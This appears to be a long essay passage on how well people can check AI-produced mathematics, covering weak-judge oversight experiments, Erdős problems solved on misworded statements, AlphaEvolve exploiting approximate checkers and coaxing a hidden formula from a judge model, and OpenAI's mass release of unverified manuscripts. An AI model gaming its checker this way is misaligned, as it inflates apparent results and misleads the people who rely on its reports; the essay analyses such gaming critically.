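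Gao and colleagues' results support Christiano up to a point. A reward model with 12 million parameters improved the answers of a model 500 times its size for a while. Khan and colleagues' human judges also did well with the help of an opposing debater. The evidence against Christiano is the eventual fall in answer quality, the mixed results for debate when the judge is simply less able, and the findings of Wen and colleagues, if they hold up. In the story-writing experiments, judges larger than the writer were still more useful than small ones. This is consistent with Wentworth's view, but Raychev and colleagues rightly say that it does not establish that judging is harder than writing, since a larger judge can be better even at an easy task.

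The two of them may be right about different kinds of work. An honest attempt at a problem contains mistakes more or less by accident, and a competent checker will find many of them. But if a process generates thousands of attempts and keeps the one the checker rated highest, the remaining mistakes are disproportionately ones the checker can't see. The selected attempt is therefore harder to check than a single honest one, even though the problem is the same. Christiano's view seems right for the correctness of a proof in Lean, because Lean has practically no blind spots for selection to exploit, but it seems much less secure for the value of a theorem.

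### Where the hidden answer comes from

All these experiments imitate a superhuman system by weakening the judge. People can answer the questions about passages by reading the passages, and the word problems are for schoolchildren. Where a gold model serves as the hidden truth, it learned its preferences from people. Gao and colleagues say their set-up leaves out any mismatch between the gold model's labels and what people want.

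That mismatch can be large. In the story-writing experiments, the hidden judge had learned from Reddit votes and matched them 79% of the time on stories by people. Yet in one setting it gave a high rating to the best version of a writer, even though 94% of that version's stories opened with the same line, a repetition that a human reader would have noticed within a few stories.

Here the mistake was easy to spot because people judge stories better than the gold model does. Researchers have no better judge to catch a mistake that all human judges share. If mathematicians consistently overrate a certain kind of theorem, a gold model or answer key based on their judgments will also score it too highly. If a system learned to produce such theorems, its real quality would still appear to be rising in the experiment.

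## Erdős problems: correct answers and meaningful ones

Lean can catch mistakes in proofs that all human judges have missed. One simple way to test AI systems beyond the human range is therefore to give them unsolved problems and count the proofs that pass Lean's check. Most attempts have used problems posed by Paul Erdős, who offered cash prizes for some of them.

In 2023 Thomas Bloom launched a website that catalogues Erdős problems. It listed 1,179 problems, 483 of them already solved, when Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) wrote *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*. Open problems are attractive as tests because they have no answer key that a model could have memorised, and because solving one seems to put the model ahead of everyone who tried before it.

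Both attractions depend on what "open" means. On Bloom's site it means roughly that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and didn't find one. A published solution may still exist, or possibly nobody has ever worked on the problem. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had found ten "open" problems on the site whose solutions were already in the literature.

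### What Lean checks

For a formal proof, someone first writes the statement in Lean, using exact definitions. The proof must then derive that statement step by step from the axioms and from theorems Lean has already accepted. Lean flags any step left as a placeholder and can list the axioms a proof relies on. A reader who trusts Lean can skip the proof, however long, and read only the statement and its definitions.

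Those still need careful reading. Suppose someone wants to say that subtracting 1 from a number always makes it smaller, and writes this in Lean as a claim about natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). Natural numbers can't be negative, so Lean defines 0 − 1 as 0, which makes the claim false for 0. An AI system could disprove it in one line and Lean would rightly accept the disproof, although the author probably meant integers, for which the claim is true.

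In the online discussion *Erdos problem #728 was solved more or less autonomously by AI*, an employee of Harmonic, which builds such AI systems, wrote that a Lean proof leaves no doubt, "assuming you have formalized the statement correctly".

Lean itself can also have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one that affected all stable versions up to 4.33.1 and made Lean accept a bogus short proof of the theorem. Lean's developers have since fixed it. A system under strong pressure to produce accepted proofs might find another, but such bugs are rare, and running important proofs through a separately written checker would reduce the risk.

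Many problems can't yet be stated in Lean. In November 2025 Kevin Buzzard noted that Lean's main library lacked definitions of both quantities in the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. A count of Lean proofs therefore favors subjects with elementary definitions, such as those Erdős liked.

### Erdős 124

Buzzard made that remark in *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), a discussion thread about a proof by Harmonic's system Aristotle. The proof was correct, and Lean had accepted it. But Erdős had posed two versions of the problem, and Aristotle had solved the easier one.

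The problem concerns sums of powers. Choose some whole numbers d₁, d₂, …, dᵣ as bases, all at least 3, such that

1/(d₁ − 1) + 1/(d₂ − 1) + … + 1/(dᵣ − 1) ≥ 1

The bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. Can you make every sufficiently large whole number by adding powers of these bases, using each power of each base at most once?

The loophole is that the zeroth power of any number is 1. If zeroth powers count, the available powers of 3, 4 and 7 are 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27 and so on. Sums of the 1s give every number up to 3. Adding the 3 extends this to 6, adding the 4 extends it to 10, and adding the 7 extends it to 17. This continues as long as each new power x is at most one more than the sum of all the smaller ones, which is always true. The powers of a base d that are smaller than x add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1), and by the condition on the bases, the total over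 all bases is at least x − 1. So every positive whole number is a sum of the available powers, which solves the problem.

The harder version comes from a 1996 paper by Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li. It allows only powers above a chosen size and requires that the bases have no common factor. Without the 1s, the smallest powers in the example are 3, 4, 7 and 9, which can't make 1, 2, 5, 6 or 8, among other numbers. The step-by-step argument therefore can't start, and the question is whether every sufficiently large number can still be made. Bloom said that Aristotle's proof appeared to have no bearing on this question.

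The easy version in Lean accurately stated a problem that Erdős himself had asked in two fairly obscure problem collections in 1997. Bloom speculated that Erdős had meant the harder version and miswritten it, but he also thought it strange that the 1996 paper didn't mention the easy argument, which might mean that its authors had overlooked it. He put the solved problem at the level of mathematical competitions. He also said it meant little that the problem had been open for 30 years, since he had just copied it onto the site and moved on.

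A few weeks later, Problem #728 became the first Erdős problem recognised as solved autonomously by AI with no earlier solution in the literature, according to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026). Its wording on the website was also vague at the time, and it was unclear what Erdős had intended.

### Seven hundred problems at once

Unlike these single cases, Feng and colleagues' study shows how common the difficulty is, because it also reports the failures. In December 2025 they ran Aletheia, Google DeepMind's mathematical research agent, on all 700 problems that Bloom's site then listed as open. Aletheia writes proofs in ordinary language, and one of its components checks them, also in ordinary language. Mathematicians then graded the solutions that passed this check.

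| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Solutions that Aletheia's own check passed | 212 |
| Solutions that people could definitely mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct on the intended reading | 13 |
| Apparently new | 4 |

Lean would have rejected the 137 flawed solutions, but not the 50 that correctly answered a question Erdős hadn't meant to ask, often a trivial one. Those 50 make up almost four fifths of the correct solutions, so if Feng and colleagues had simply counted correct proofs, they would have overstated Aletheia's useful output about fivefold.

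Some of the 50 resulted mainly from missing or incorrect information. Nobody had given Aletheia the conventions on Bloom's site, so it often used another valid meaning of a technical term. Sometimes the source was wrong. For Erdős 75, Aletheia correctly solved a nontrivial problem that the site had accurately copied from one of Erdős's papers, but experts established that Erdős had misstated his question there.

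The mathematicians had more trouble checking the literature than checking the proofs. Nine of the 13 meaningful solutions had published precedents. At one stage nine had seemed new, but that number fell to four as outside experts, and later the public, pointed out earlier work. (The survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) gives five, probably from an earlier version of the study.) An offhand remark in a 1981 paper had settled one problem, and another was a variant of a question from a 2012 Chinese olympiad selection test. Feng and colleagues say that none of the four remaining solutions would make a research paper, and that some are at the level of student exercises.

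Without verification in Lean, even correctness was partly a matter of opinion. Five mathematicians graded Aletheia's first solution to Erdős 1051, the most interesting of the four. One rejected it because it justified an important step only by citing "standard" theorems. The other four accepted it, and the five never reached agreement.

A few badly worded problems could explain why so many correct solutions missed the point. Suppose that 5% of the 700 problems are worded so that an easy answer exists, and that a system solves 80% of those but only 2% of the rest. It will solve 28 badly worded problems and 13 sound ones, so about two thirds of its successes will be worthless. If it could solve half of the sound problems, fewer than a tenth of its successes would be on badly worded ones. Bad wording should therefore matter less as systems improve, unless their makers train them to maximise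 the number of accepted solutions, which might reward looking for loopholes more than doing mathematics.

### A search that exploits its checker

AlphaEvolve, another Google DeepMind system, does maximise a score. It searches for mathematical objects, such as arrangements of points, by having a language model write variants of a search program. A checker scores what each program finds, and the best programs go into the next round. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried it on 67 problems. AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known result for 23 of them and matched it for 36, as Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports.

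They also saw what they call a "cheating phenomenon". Their checkers often tested an approximation of the real condition, and AlphaEvolve found objects that satisfied only the approximation. For example, a problem may require a function that is never negative. A program can't test infinitely many points, so it tests a grid, and a function that dips below zero only between the grid points will pass.

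One of the 67 problems asks whether every convex polygon has a vertex with no four other vertices at the same distance from it. AlphaEvolve searched for a counterexample, a convex polygon in which every vertex has four others at the same distance from it. Terence Tao, one of the team, has said that their first checker treated distances as equal if they differed by a tiny amount. AlphaEvolve put several vertices in almost the same place, which made their distances from any other vertex practically equal.

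The team corrected this by holding the polygon's overall size constant and dividing its error by the square of its shortest side. If the shortest side is 0.001, the error is multiplied by a million, so crowding the vertices together no longer helps. With the new score, AlphaEvolve found polygons in which every vertex has three others equally far from it, which people already knew to be possible, but none in which every vertex has four.

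Another problem asks for seven infinitely long cylinders of equal radius that all touch one another. Nearly parallel cylinders can meet extremely far away, where rounding errors could make a near miss look like contact. Georgiev and colleagues therefore required all contacts to lie inside a cube 100 times as wide as a cylinder's radius. For a problem about points and lines, they allowed only points with whole-number coordinates and lines with rational slopes. This made the check exact but ruled out some arrangements that might have been better.

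In a side experiment, AlphaEvolve wrote programs to identify a hidden mathematical function by questioning a cheap language model that had access to it. Later programs phrased their questions in a way that made the model reveal the formula. Georgiev and colleagues stopped the leak by counting any reply other than "yes" or "no" as "yes". The model still got many of the harder questions wrong.

These are examples of extremal Goodhart. Nearly equal distances in an ordinary polygon may well indicate that an exact solution is close, but in the polygons AlphaEvolve found by optimizing hard for the score, they indicated crowded vertices. The repairs worked because mathematicians could look at a top-scoring object and see at once that it wasn't what they wanted.

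### The unit distance conjecture

In May 2026 an OpenAI model solved an open problem that was neither easy nor badly worded, although the earlier evidence might suggest that AI systems solve only problems of those two kinds.

Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. A square grid with spacing 1 gives about 2n pairs, because each point has four neighbors at distance 1 and each pair involves two points. A different spacing does better. Each point in the grid has 16 others at distance √65, since 65 is both 1 + 64 and 16 + 49, so if you shrink the grid until that distance becomes 1, you get about 8n pairs. Using larger and larger numbers in place of 65, Erdős reached

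n^(1 + c/log log n)

for some constant c. As n grows, the extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero. He conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better, meaning that the exponent must always approach 1, and most experts believed him.

OpenAI (2026) ran an internal general-purpose model on a collection of Erdős problems and announced that the model had disproved this. For infinitely many values of n, some arrangements have at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number.

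Nine mathematicians explain the proof and comment on it in a companion paper, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). The points of a square grid correspond to the complex numbers a + bi with whole-number a and b. The new construction replaces these with richer number systems that fill a space of f complex dimensions, takes the points in a bounded region of that space and projects them onto the plane. In the companion paper's version,

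number of points ≤ A^f

average number of neighbors at distance 1 ≥ B^f

where A and B are constants greater than 1. Each point therefore has at least n^δ neighbors on average, with δ = log B / log A.

The hard part is keeping B above 1 as f grows. Will Sawin, one of the nine, explains why people might have missed the idea. The natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to pick one richer number system and take more and more points from it. This gives essentially the same bound for every system, so there seems to be no reason to go on. The model instead kept the region fixed and let the number system grow. Number theorists already knew that suitable systems exist.

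The companion paper's worked example gives a δ of about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Sawin soon raised it to 0.014, but Senger (2026) points out in *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* that a large gap remains below the best upper bound, n^(4/3). Even with 0.014, if c is 1, the new formula overtakes Erdős's only when n has more than 10³⁰ digits, so a search like AlphaEvolve's, which scores actual arrangements of points, could hardly have found this improvement.

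### Why experts could judge it

Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, wrote in the companion paper that he would have recommended acceptance without any hesitation if a person had submitted the proof to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's most selective journals. He added that no previous AI-generated proof had come close to that standard. Jacob Tsimerman, who had once tried to find a counterexample, would have accepted the proof for any journal. This is strong evidence that AI systems can produce mathematics that experts value, and a count of only trivial Erdős problems would not have provided it.

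The circumstances were unusually good for judging the model's answer. Mathematicians had studied the question for 80 years and agreed on what it meant, and Erdős had offered $500 for either a proof or a disproof, so nobody could say that the model had answered the wrong question.

Experts who could check the proof were also available. Gowers said he lacked the background in number theory to assess the argument in detail, but OpenAI researchers had asked Daniel Litt, who knew that area, to check it, and he soon convinced himself that it was correct. Another of the nine, Victor Wang, says checking went smoothly because the digested proof takes only a few pages for someone with a semester or two of graduate number theory. He thinks people might have been less willing to check the details if it had been even a bit longer. Such reluctance would seriously limit the checking of longer proofs. OpenAI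 released 722 manuscripts in October 2026, and according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) about half of them were unverified at the time.

The experts disagreed somewhat about how impressive the achievement was. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that a similar group of specialists, asked to look for a counterexample, would have found one in about the time the experts spent studying the model's. But she concedes that without the model's proof, there was no particular reason for anyone to assemble such a group. Bloom was less impressed once he learned the result was a counterexample, because a proof of the conjecture would probably have needed powerful new geometric tools. His answer to whether mathematicians now understand discrete geometry better was a "moderated yes", because number theory turned out to be much more relevant to such questions than anyone suspected.

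Gowers was also relieved, and tried to explain why. He suggests measuring the difficulty of a proof by the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. If the hints take k bits and the expert then needs time t, the difficulty is roughly 2^k + t, because without hints the expert could try all 2^k possibilities. For this proof, the first hints might be to look for a counterexample and to generalise Erdős's grid. Gowers guesses that the full list is fairly short, and shorter than the list for the best human work on a related problem, though he says he is speculating wildly. The measure is appealing, but only someone who understands a proof can estimate how many hints it takes.

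Wood's other warning is harder to answer. A published success doesn't show how often AI systems have claimed proofs that were wrong, and she expects that it will often be easier for them to convince people they have a proof than to find a correct one.

### Two disproofs of one conjecture

Formal proof does answer that warning, as long as people agree on the statement. But even the unit distance conjecture has more than one formal version. Reservoir, an index of Lean software, lists a formal proof based on a one-page disproof by L. Alpöge. It shows that for every constant C, however large, some arbitrarily large sets of points have more than

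n^(1 + C/log log n)

pairs at distance 1. The listing calls this the literal negation of what Erdős conjectured in 1946. But it is much weaker than the OpenAI model's result. It rules out any single constant in Erdős's formula, yet the exponent could still approach 1 as n grows, which is what mathematicians usually mean by the conjecture.

Lean can guarantee that both disproofs are correct, but not which of them settles the question that people had worked on since 1946. An exact checker prevents false proofs, apart from the occasional bug, but it doesn't protect against a badly chosen or badly worded statement. If a company trains a system to collect accepted proofs, the easiest way for the system to score higher may be to find statements that are easier than they look.

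Agreeing on the statements before the system starts removes much of this danger. Adamczewski and Bloom agreed on them in advance for Epoch's set of 68 open problems, but this approach only works for questions that people have already asked and care about.

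## OpenAI's Navier-Stokes paper and 722 manuscripts: who could check them

The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. For about 90 years nobody knew whether the speed of a smooth three-dimensional flow could grow without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

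On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier-Stokes problem. Four weeks later the company posted 722 more manuscripts by the same model in a single day. Nine mathematicians had examined and explained the unit distance proof, but nobody could organise a similar review for hundreds of papers at once.

### Navier-Stokes in 88 hours

According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company began training the model on 28 August. On 1 September its researchers heard rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and they set the model to work on all the open ones. Many copies of the model worked in parallel as agents that could run code and message others in their group. About 100 agents first found a breakdown in the Euler equations, a simpler version of Navier-Stokes without viscosity, the internal friction that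 smooths out a flow. OpenAI then moved agents to Navier-Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. The successful group had about 10,000 agents and finished 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean.

The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens (word fragments) while working on Navier-Stokes, or nearly 800 million for each page of the 166-page paper.

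The official problem has four versions. Solving it means proving either that the flow always stays smooth (A and B) or that it can break down (C and D). OpenAI claims to have proved C and D. In its example, a fluid starts at rest, a smooth outside force acts on it, and a vortex shrinks and spins ever faster while its energy stays finite. The official wording allows such a force, so using one isn't a loophole, though a breakdown without any force would be a stronger result.

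OpenAI first announced the proof on a call with reporters, before outsiders could read it. Stan (2026) complained about this the same day in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof*. The company then released the paper and the Lean version. Two weeks later, mathematicians told NPR that they believed the proof was technically correct but had learned very little from it (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026). Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thought the proof could help the field after serious rewriting.

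The Lean version may not settle the matter either. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, wrote in Information Age (2026) that AI-generated formalisations, including the one for Navier-Stokes, have had problems, though she gives no details. As of September, the Clay Institute had not accepted the proof, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*.

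Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had also been working on the problem. They alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this and says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before the pair released it, though it can't rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

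Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger solution of their own on 20 November. A stronger theorem normally implies the weaker one, so if theirs holds, OpenAI's conclusion is probably right even if there is a mistake in its 166-page paper. Nobody seems to have refuted either proof by late November.

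### The October release

On 6 October OpenAI published the manuscripts on the code-sharing site GitHub. The company had widened its tests to thousands of open problems after the model reached the top of its existing mathematics benchmarks, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Most results came from one fixed procedure, which on average used as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which OpenAI sells to the public.

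| Item | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems that OpenAI posed to the model | about 4,000 |
| Problems with a published result | 372 |
| Manuscripts about those results | 722 |
| Problems with a formal proof at release | 127 |
| Problems with a published summary of the model's reasoning | 10 |
| Manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew within a day | 3 |
| Manuscripts that OpenAI revised at the same time | 14 |

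There are about two manuscripts per problem because many problems also have manuscripts giving consequences of the main result or alternative proofs, so one error can affect several manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* explains that all three withdrawals came from one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that none of the three had a Lean proof. The theorems may still be true even though their proofs were withdrawn.

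Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI found 17 faulty manuscripts in its own audit, a day after publishing. One of the corrections concerned only an outdated citation. The error rate would be low if these were all the faults, but Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch that he expected more.

OpenAI kept adding formal proofs, and by mid-October it claimed to have them for about 42% of the manuscripts, or roughly 300. *Primes between 8th powers?* (2026), a sceptical paper by a mathematician, objects that automatic translation from English into Lean is not always reliable. Someone therefore still has to read each formal statement.

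Lean also doesn't help determine whether a result is new. In August OpenAI announced ten results by Astra in a paper of nearly 250 pages and claimed that nobody had made progress on the main problems for at least a decade. Experts who read it closely over the following days told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. The October release covered 372 problems, and many of its manuscripts were over 100 pages long.

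### What the count of 372 leaves out

OpenAI published the results it considered significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. OpenAI did not say which of the other problems the model had failed to solve, so the 372 successes out of about 4,000 problems don't give a success rate. The rate would be higher if the model also solved many problems that OpenAI considered too minor to publish, and lower if many of the published proofs are wrong.

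The missing failures also affect how far readers can trust an unchecked manuscript. Suppose the model solved 300 of the 4,000 problems and wrote a false proof for each of the other 3,700. If OpenAI's screening passed 2% of the false proofs, 74 of them would join the 300 real solutions, and about a fifth of the release would be wrong. If Lean had cleared 127 of the solutions, all the errors would be among the other 247, and 30% of those would be wrong. But if the model had solved 3,000 problems, the same screening would have let through only 20 false proofs.

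These numbers are invented, but the model probably did write confident solutions to problems it couldn't solve. thezvi quotes the prompt's instruction to resolve the problem and present a full solution even if the problem was "open".

Selecting results for their significance can raise the share that are wrong. A mistaken proof of a famous conjecture looks as significant as a correct one, and correct proofs are rarer for famous conjectures than for others. If the model solved 1% of the most famous problems and the screening still passed 2% of its failed attempts, about two thirds of the published solutions to those problems would be wrong. The most impressive claims in such a release therefore need the most checking, and formal proofs are most valuable for those claims.

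### Advice that OpenAI partly followed

After its Navier-Stokes work, OpenAI approached several mathematicians about an external advisory board. With OpenAI's agreement, they instead formed an independent group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). Its nine members include Timothy Gowers and Melanie Matchett Wood, who had both commented on the unit distance proof. The members are unpaid and may criticise OpenAI in public, but they have no power over its decisions. Rai (2026) adds in *OpenAI's model solves 100+ maths problems, company forms advisory group* that they do not advise the company on how fast to proceed.

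The group published its recommendations on 29 September, a week before the release. The table combines the accounts in Boursorama's *Un modèle mystérieux d'OpenAI réalise des avancées en mathématiques* and Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

| Recommendation | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Release results promptly, through the usual academic channels | Released them promptly, but on GitHub |
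| Provide formal proofs | Provided them for some results |
| Say how many problems the model attempted | Gave a total of about 4,000 |
| Disclose the computing cost | Gave an average, with no figures for individual problems |
| Name the model | Did not name it |
| Publish the prompts | Did not publish them |

The group also asked AI companies not to use mathematical results as marketing and to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models. Boursorama does not list either request among the recommendations that OpenAI followed.

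The missing prompts and the unreleased model matter more for judging the system's ability than for judging whether the theorems are true. OpenAI says that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, thinks people should treat this claim as unverified until others can use the model and replicate the results. If OpenAI had needed a thousand attempts to get a correct proof, the proof would still be valid, but the model would look much less capable.

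AGMAI's involvement was not peer review either. International Business Times reports that the group had not endorsed the findings, although Engadget described it as having confirmed the breakthroughs. The group called the release the beginning of the process of human understanding.

### First verdicts

The most widely quoted praise came from Alex Kontorovich, a number theorist at Rutgers University, on the day of the release. He was responding to a claim about the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. He wrote that if a person had done this, it would be "an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked" (Roberts, *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*).

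Other experts could hardly read the papers. One of Lee's senior colleagues tried to read the manuscript in which the model had solved one of his favourite problems. He told her that if he had received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin". *Primes between 8th powers?* likewise says that journals would reject most of the 722 manuscripts without sending them to referees.

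These verdicts are compatible because Kontorovich was judging a theorem and the editor was judging an explanation. Kontorovich could judge the theorem within hours because number theorists had long wanted such a result and already knew what would follow from it. His praise depends on the proof being right. The editor's verdict shows only that the explanation was bad.

Among human authors, readability and correctness usually go together. A person who can prove a major theorem can normally explain it to specialists, and an unreadable paper that claims to solve a famous problem is usually wrong. Editors rely on this when they reject such papers after a quick look, because they could never check them all. This rule may fail badly for this model, because some of its unreadable manuscripts may be correct and important, and an editor who followed the rule would reject those too.

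AI judges may make a similar mistake. When Lee asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the high-profile results, it called the result "a serious hallucination". She doesn't name the result, so it is unknown whether it held up. But a model trained on human writing would have good reason to doubt a sudden solution to a famous problem.

### The zero-free region

The zeta function takes complex numbers as input, and mathematicians want to know where it equals zero. Apart from some well-understood cases, all its zeros have a real part between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis is that this real part is always 1/2. Before October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a margin next to 1 that narrowed as the imaginary part grew.

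In its manuscript of 30 September, OpenAI claims that no zeros have a real part greater than 7/8, which leaves a zero-free margin of fixed width. Since the zeros are symmetric about 1/2, their real parts would all lie between 1/8 and 7/8. A second manuscript, which people edited for readability, uses a different method to prove the weaker bound 11/12. Mathematicians call results of this kind the quasi-Riemann hypothesis.

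Specialists began with the more readable manuscript. Alexander Dunn of Georgia Tech had helped develop some of the techniques it uses. According to kwnorton's *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann* (2026), he said on 22 October, 16 days after the release, that he believed it was correct, but he and others were still reviewing the argument and its sources. *A certified classical-strip comparison for the de Bruijn-Newman constant* (2026) notes that OpenAI's own description of its Lean files lists a formal proof of the 7/8 bound for the zeta function.

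Others started to build on the claim before anyone had finished checking it. *A conditional bound Λ ≤ 0.13963 for the de Bruijn–Newman constant* (2026) derives a consequence of the 7/8 bound, which it treats as a hypothesis, and states that its author examined neither the proof nor the formalisation. *Amplified moments and a refinement of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) lowers the bound from 0.875 to about 0.8749, but it also assumes parts of OpenAI's argument. These papers show that people found the result useful, but they don't independently confirm it.

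*Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) is better evidence, because it extends OpenAI's argument and proves its own conclusions in Lean. In November, *Proof of the Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using ℚ[i]* (2026) gave another proof of a result of this kind. Its author had the idea, GPT-6.1 Sol wrote the first proof, and the author then improved it. *Improved zero-free half-planes* also acknowledges help from GPT-6.1 Sol, so even the follow-up work came partly from AI.

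On 20 November, Alpöge released the proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's Claude. It was 17 million lines of Lean, with no conventional paper. By the next day, independent mathematicians had run it through several Lean checkers, which accepted every step, according to Understanding AI. Under the full hypothesis, every nontrivial zero has real part 1/2, so OpenAI's claim about the zeta function follows immediately. After 45 days, experts no longer needed to check OpenAI's argument to know that its most celebrated conclusion was true, unless all the checkers share a bug or the formal statement is wrong.

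### A broken measure, too few checkers or a real advance

If solved open problems no longer indicated good mathematics, the most impressive results in the release should have failed when checked or answered questions that nobody had meant to ask. By late November, neither had happened to the zeta result. Many of the recent solutions to the 68 Erdős problems also came from this release, and Bloom, not OpenAI, chose those problems.

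The number of manuscripts depends on how many problems OpenAI posed to the model, how it divided the results into papers and which ones it chose to publish. For a human mathematician, 722 papers would represent several careers of work, most of it in a form that colleagues could use. The count doesn't have that meaning here, even if every theorem is correct.

There is much better evidence for a shortage of checkers. OpenAI released 245 of the 372 results without a formal proof. If each took one specialist two weeks to check, the total would be about ten years of full-time work. That would be less than three hours each for the more than 8,000 mathematicians who later signed a letter in which Fields medallists objected to the AI companies' approach, but the work is hard to share because only a few people know enough about any one problem. Dunn's group needed more than two weeks to check a manuscript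 close to his own research. Some experts may also refuse, since the Association for Human Mathematics asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

Some results also get far more attention than others. The zeta result attracted at least five follow-up papers within two months, while an obscure result may have no readers. Nobody appears to have published how many of the 372 results outside experts have confirmed. Formal proofs would relieve much of the shortage of reviewers, since Astra formalised the Navier-Stokes proof in only 17 hours, but people would still have to check the statements and search the literature.

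Martin Hairer, a Fields medallist and a member of AGMAI, told Hindustan Times that the importance of a problem eventually shows in the new lines of research it opens and in how its proof helps explain other problems. At least one result from the release may already meet that standard. According to thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge's timeline of his work on the hypothesis starts with an OpenAI result of 6 October. That result involved a method of Stepanov's for proving an analogue of the hypothesis, and Alpöge describes his own argument as a descendant of that method.

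This is good evidence that the release contained mathematics of lasting value, though it took an expert working with another AI system to get this much out of it so quickly. Alpöge says Claude far outpaced him near the end, and he expects people will greatly simplify the argument. Mathematicians will probably spend months working out how it works.

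## Whether a solved problem still indicates understanding

When a person proved a famous conjecture, other mathematicians could usually assume that the proof contained a new idea and that its author understood it. A proof by an AI system may contain no new idea, or one that nobody understands yet.

Three days after OpenAI announced its Navier-Stokes proof, 25 Fields medallists, including Terence Tao, published a declaration titled *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They compare famous problems to lighthouses by which mathematicians can see how far their understanding of a subject has come. They write that solving one has been "a certain sign of new insights and interesting methods", but is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. They fear that AI companies, which treat these problems as benchmarks, may pursue solutions in a way that works against this understanding.

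### The argument in premises

The declaration doesn't set its argument out formally, but it seems to need five premises.

1. The main goal of mathematics is understanding.
2. Until recently, anyone who solved a famous problem had found new insights or methods.
3. AI systems can solve such problems without adding to anyone's understanding.
4. New ideas become part of mathematics only once people have discussed, simplified and taught them.
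5. If AI companies produce solutions faster and faster, people will do less of that work, and open problems will lead to fewer new ideas.

The claim about the goal of mathematics is a judgment about what matters. The other four premises are empirical, and the declaration offers no data for any of them.

The boldest prediction is that people will do less of the work, because it implies that a larger supply of solved problems would leave mathematicians understanding less. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this the strong Goodhart's law. Otherwise, solved problems would only be a weaker sign of understanding than they used to be. For understanding to decline, solutions and understanding have to compete for something scarce, as the attributes do in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. They would most likely compete for mathematicians' time and the credit for solving a problem first.

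### Why people needed new ideas to solve old problems

Mathematicians described understanding as their goal long before AI systems could prove anything. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the topologist William Thurston argued that a mathematician's job is to advance human understanding of mathematics, and that proving theorems is only one way to do it. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis quotes Thurston's later remark that even Fermat's Last Theorem matters mainly because the challenge of proving it led people to new mathematics.

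The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed in June, values proofs because they make a result certain and show people why it is true. A Lean file with millions of lines is very good for establishing that a result is true but poor for explaining why.

David Bessis, a former research mathematician, argues that solved problems were a good proxy for understanding because people find it so hard to prove theorems. They could only make progress by patiently building new concepts until a problem that had looked hopeless became manageable. A solved conjecture was a kind of "cryptographic proof" that someone had invented a worthwhile concept, because it was almost impossible to solve a conjecture any other way.

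He uses his own career as an example. He became well known for solving a classical problem, the K(π,1) conjecture for finite complex reflection groups. He thinks his better work was the definitions that made the solution possible, which he left in a preprint and never submitted to a journal. Mathematicians give most of the credit for theorems and hardly any for definitions or exposition. That did little harm as long as the people who proved the theorems also produced the definitions and exposition.

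If Bessis is right, the link between solutions and concepts came from a limitation of human minds, so there is no reason to expect it in a system without that limitation. Manheim and Garrabrant describe this kind of change of regime. Solved problems may have been an excellent measure of understanding for every human mathematician, but a different process now produces the solutions.

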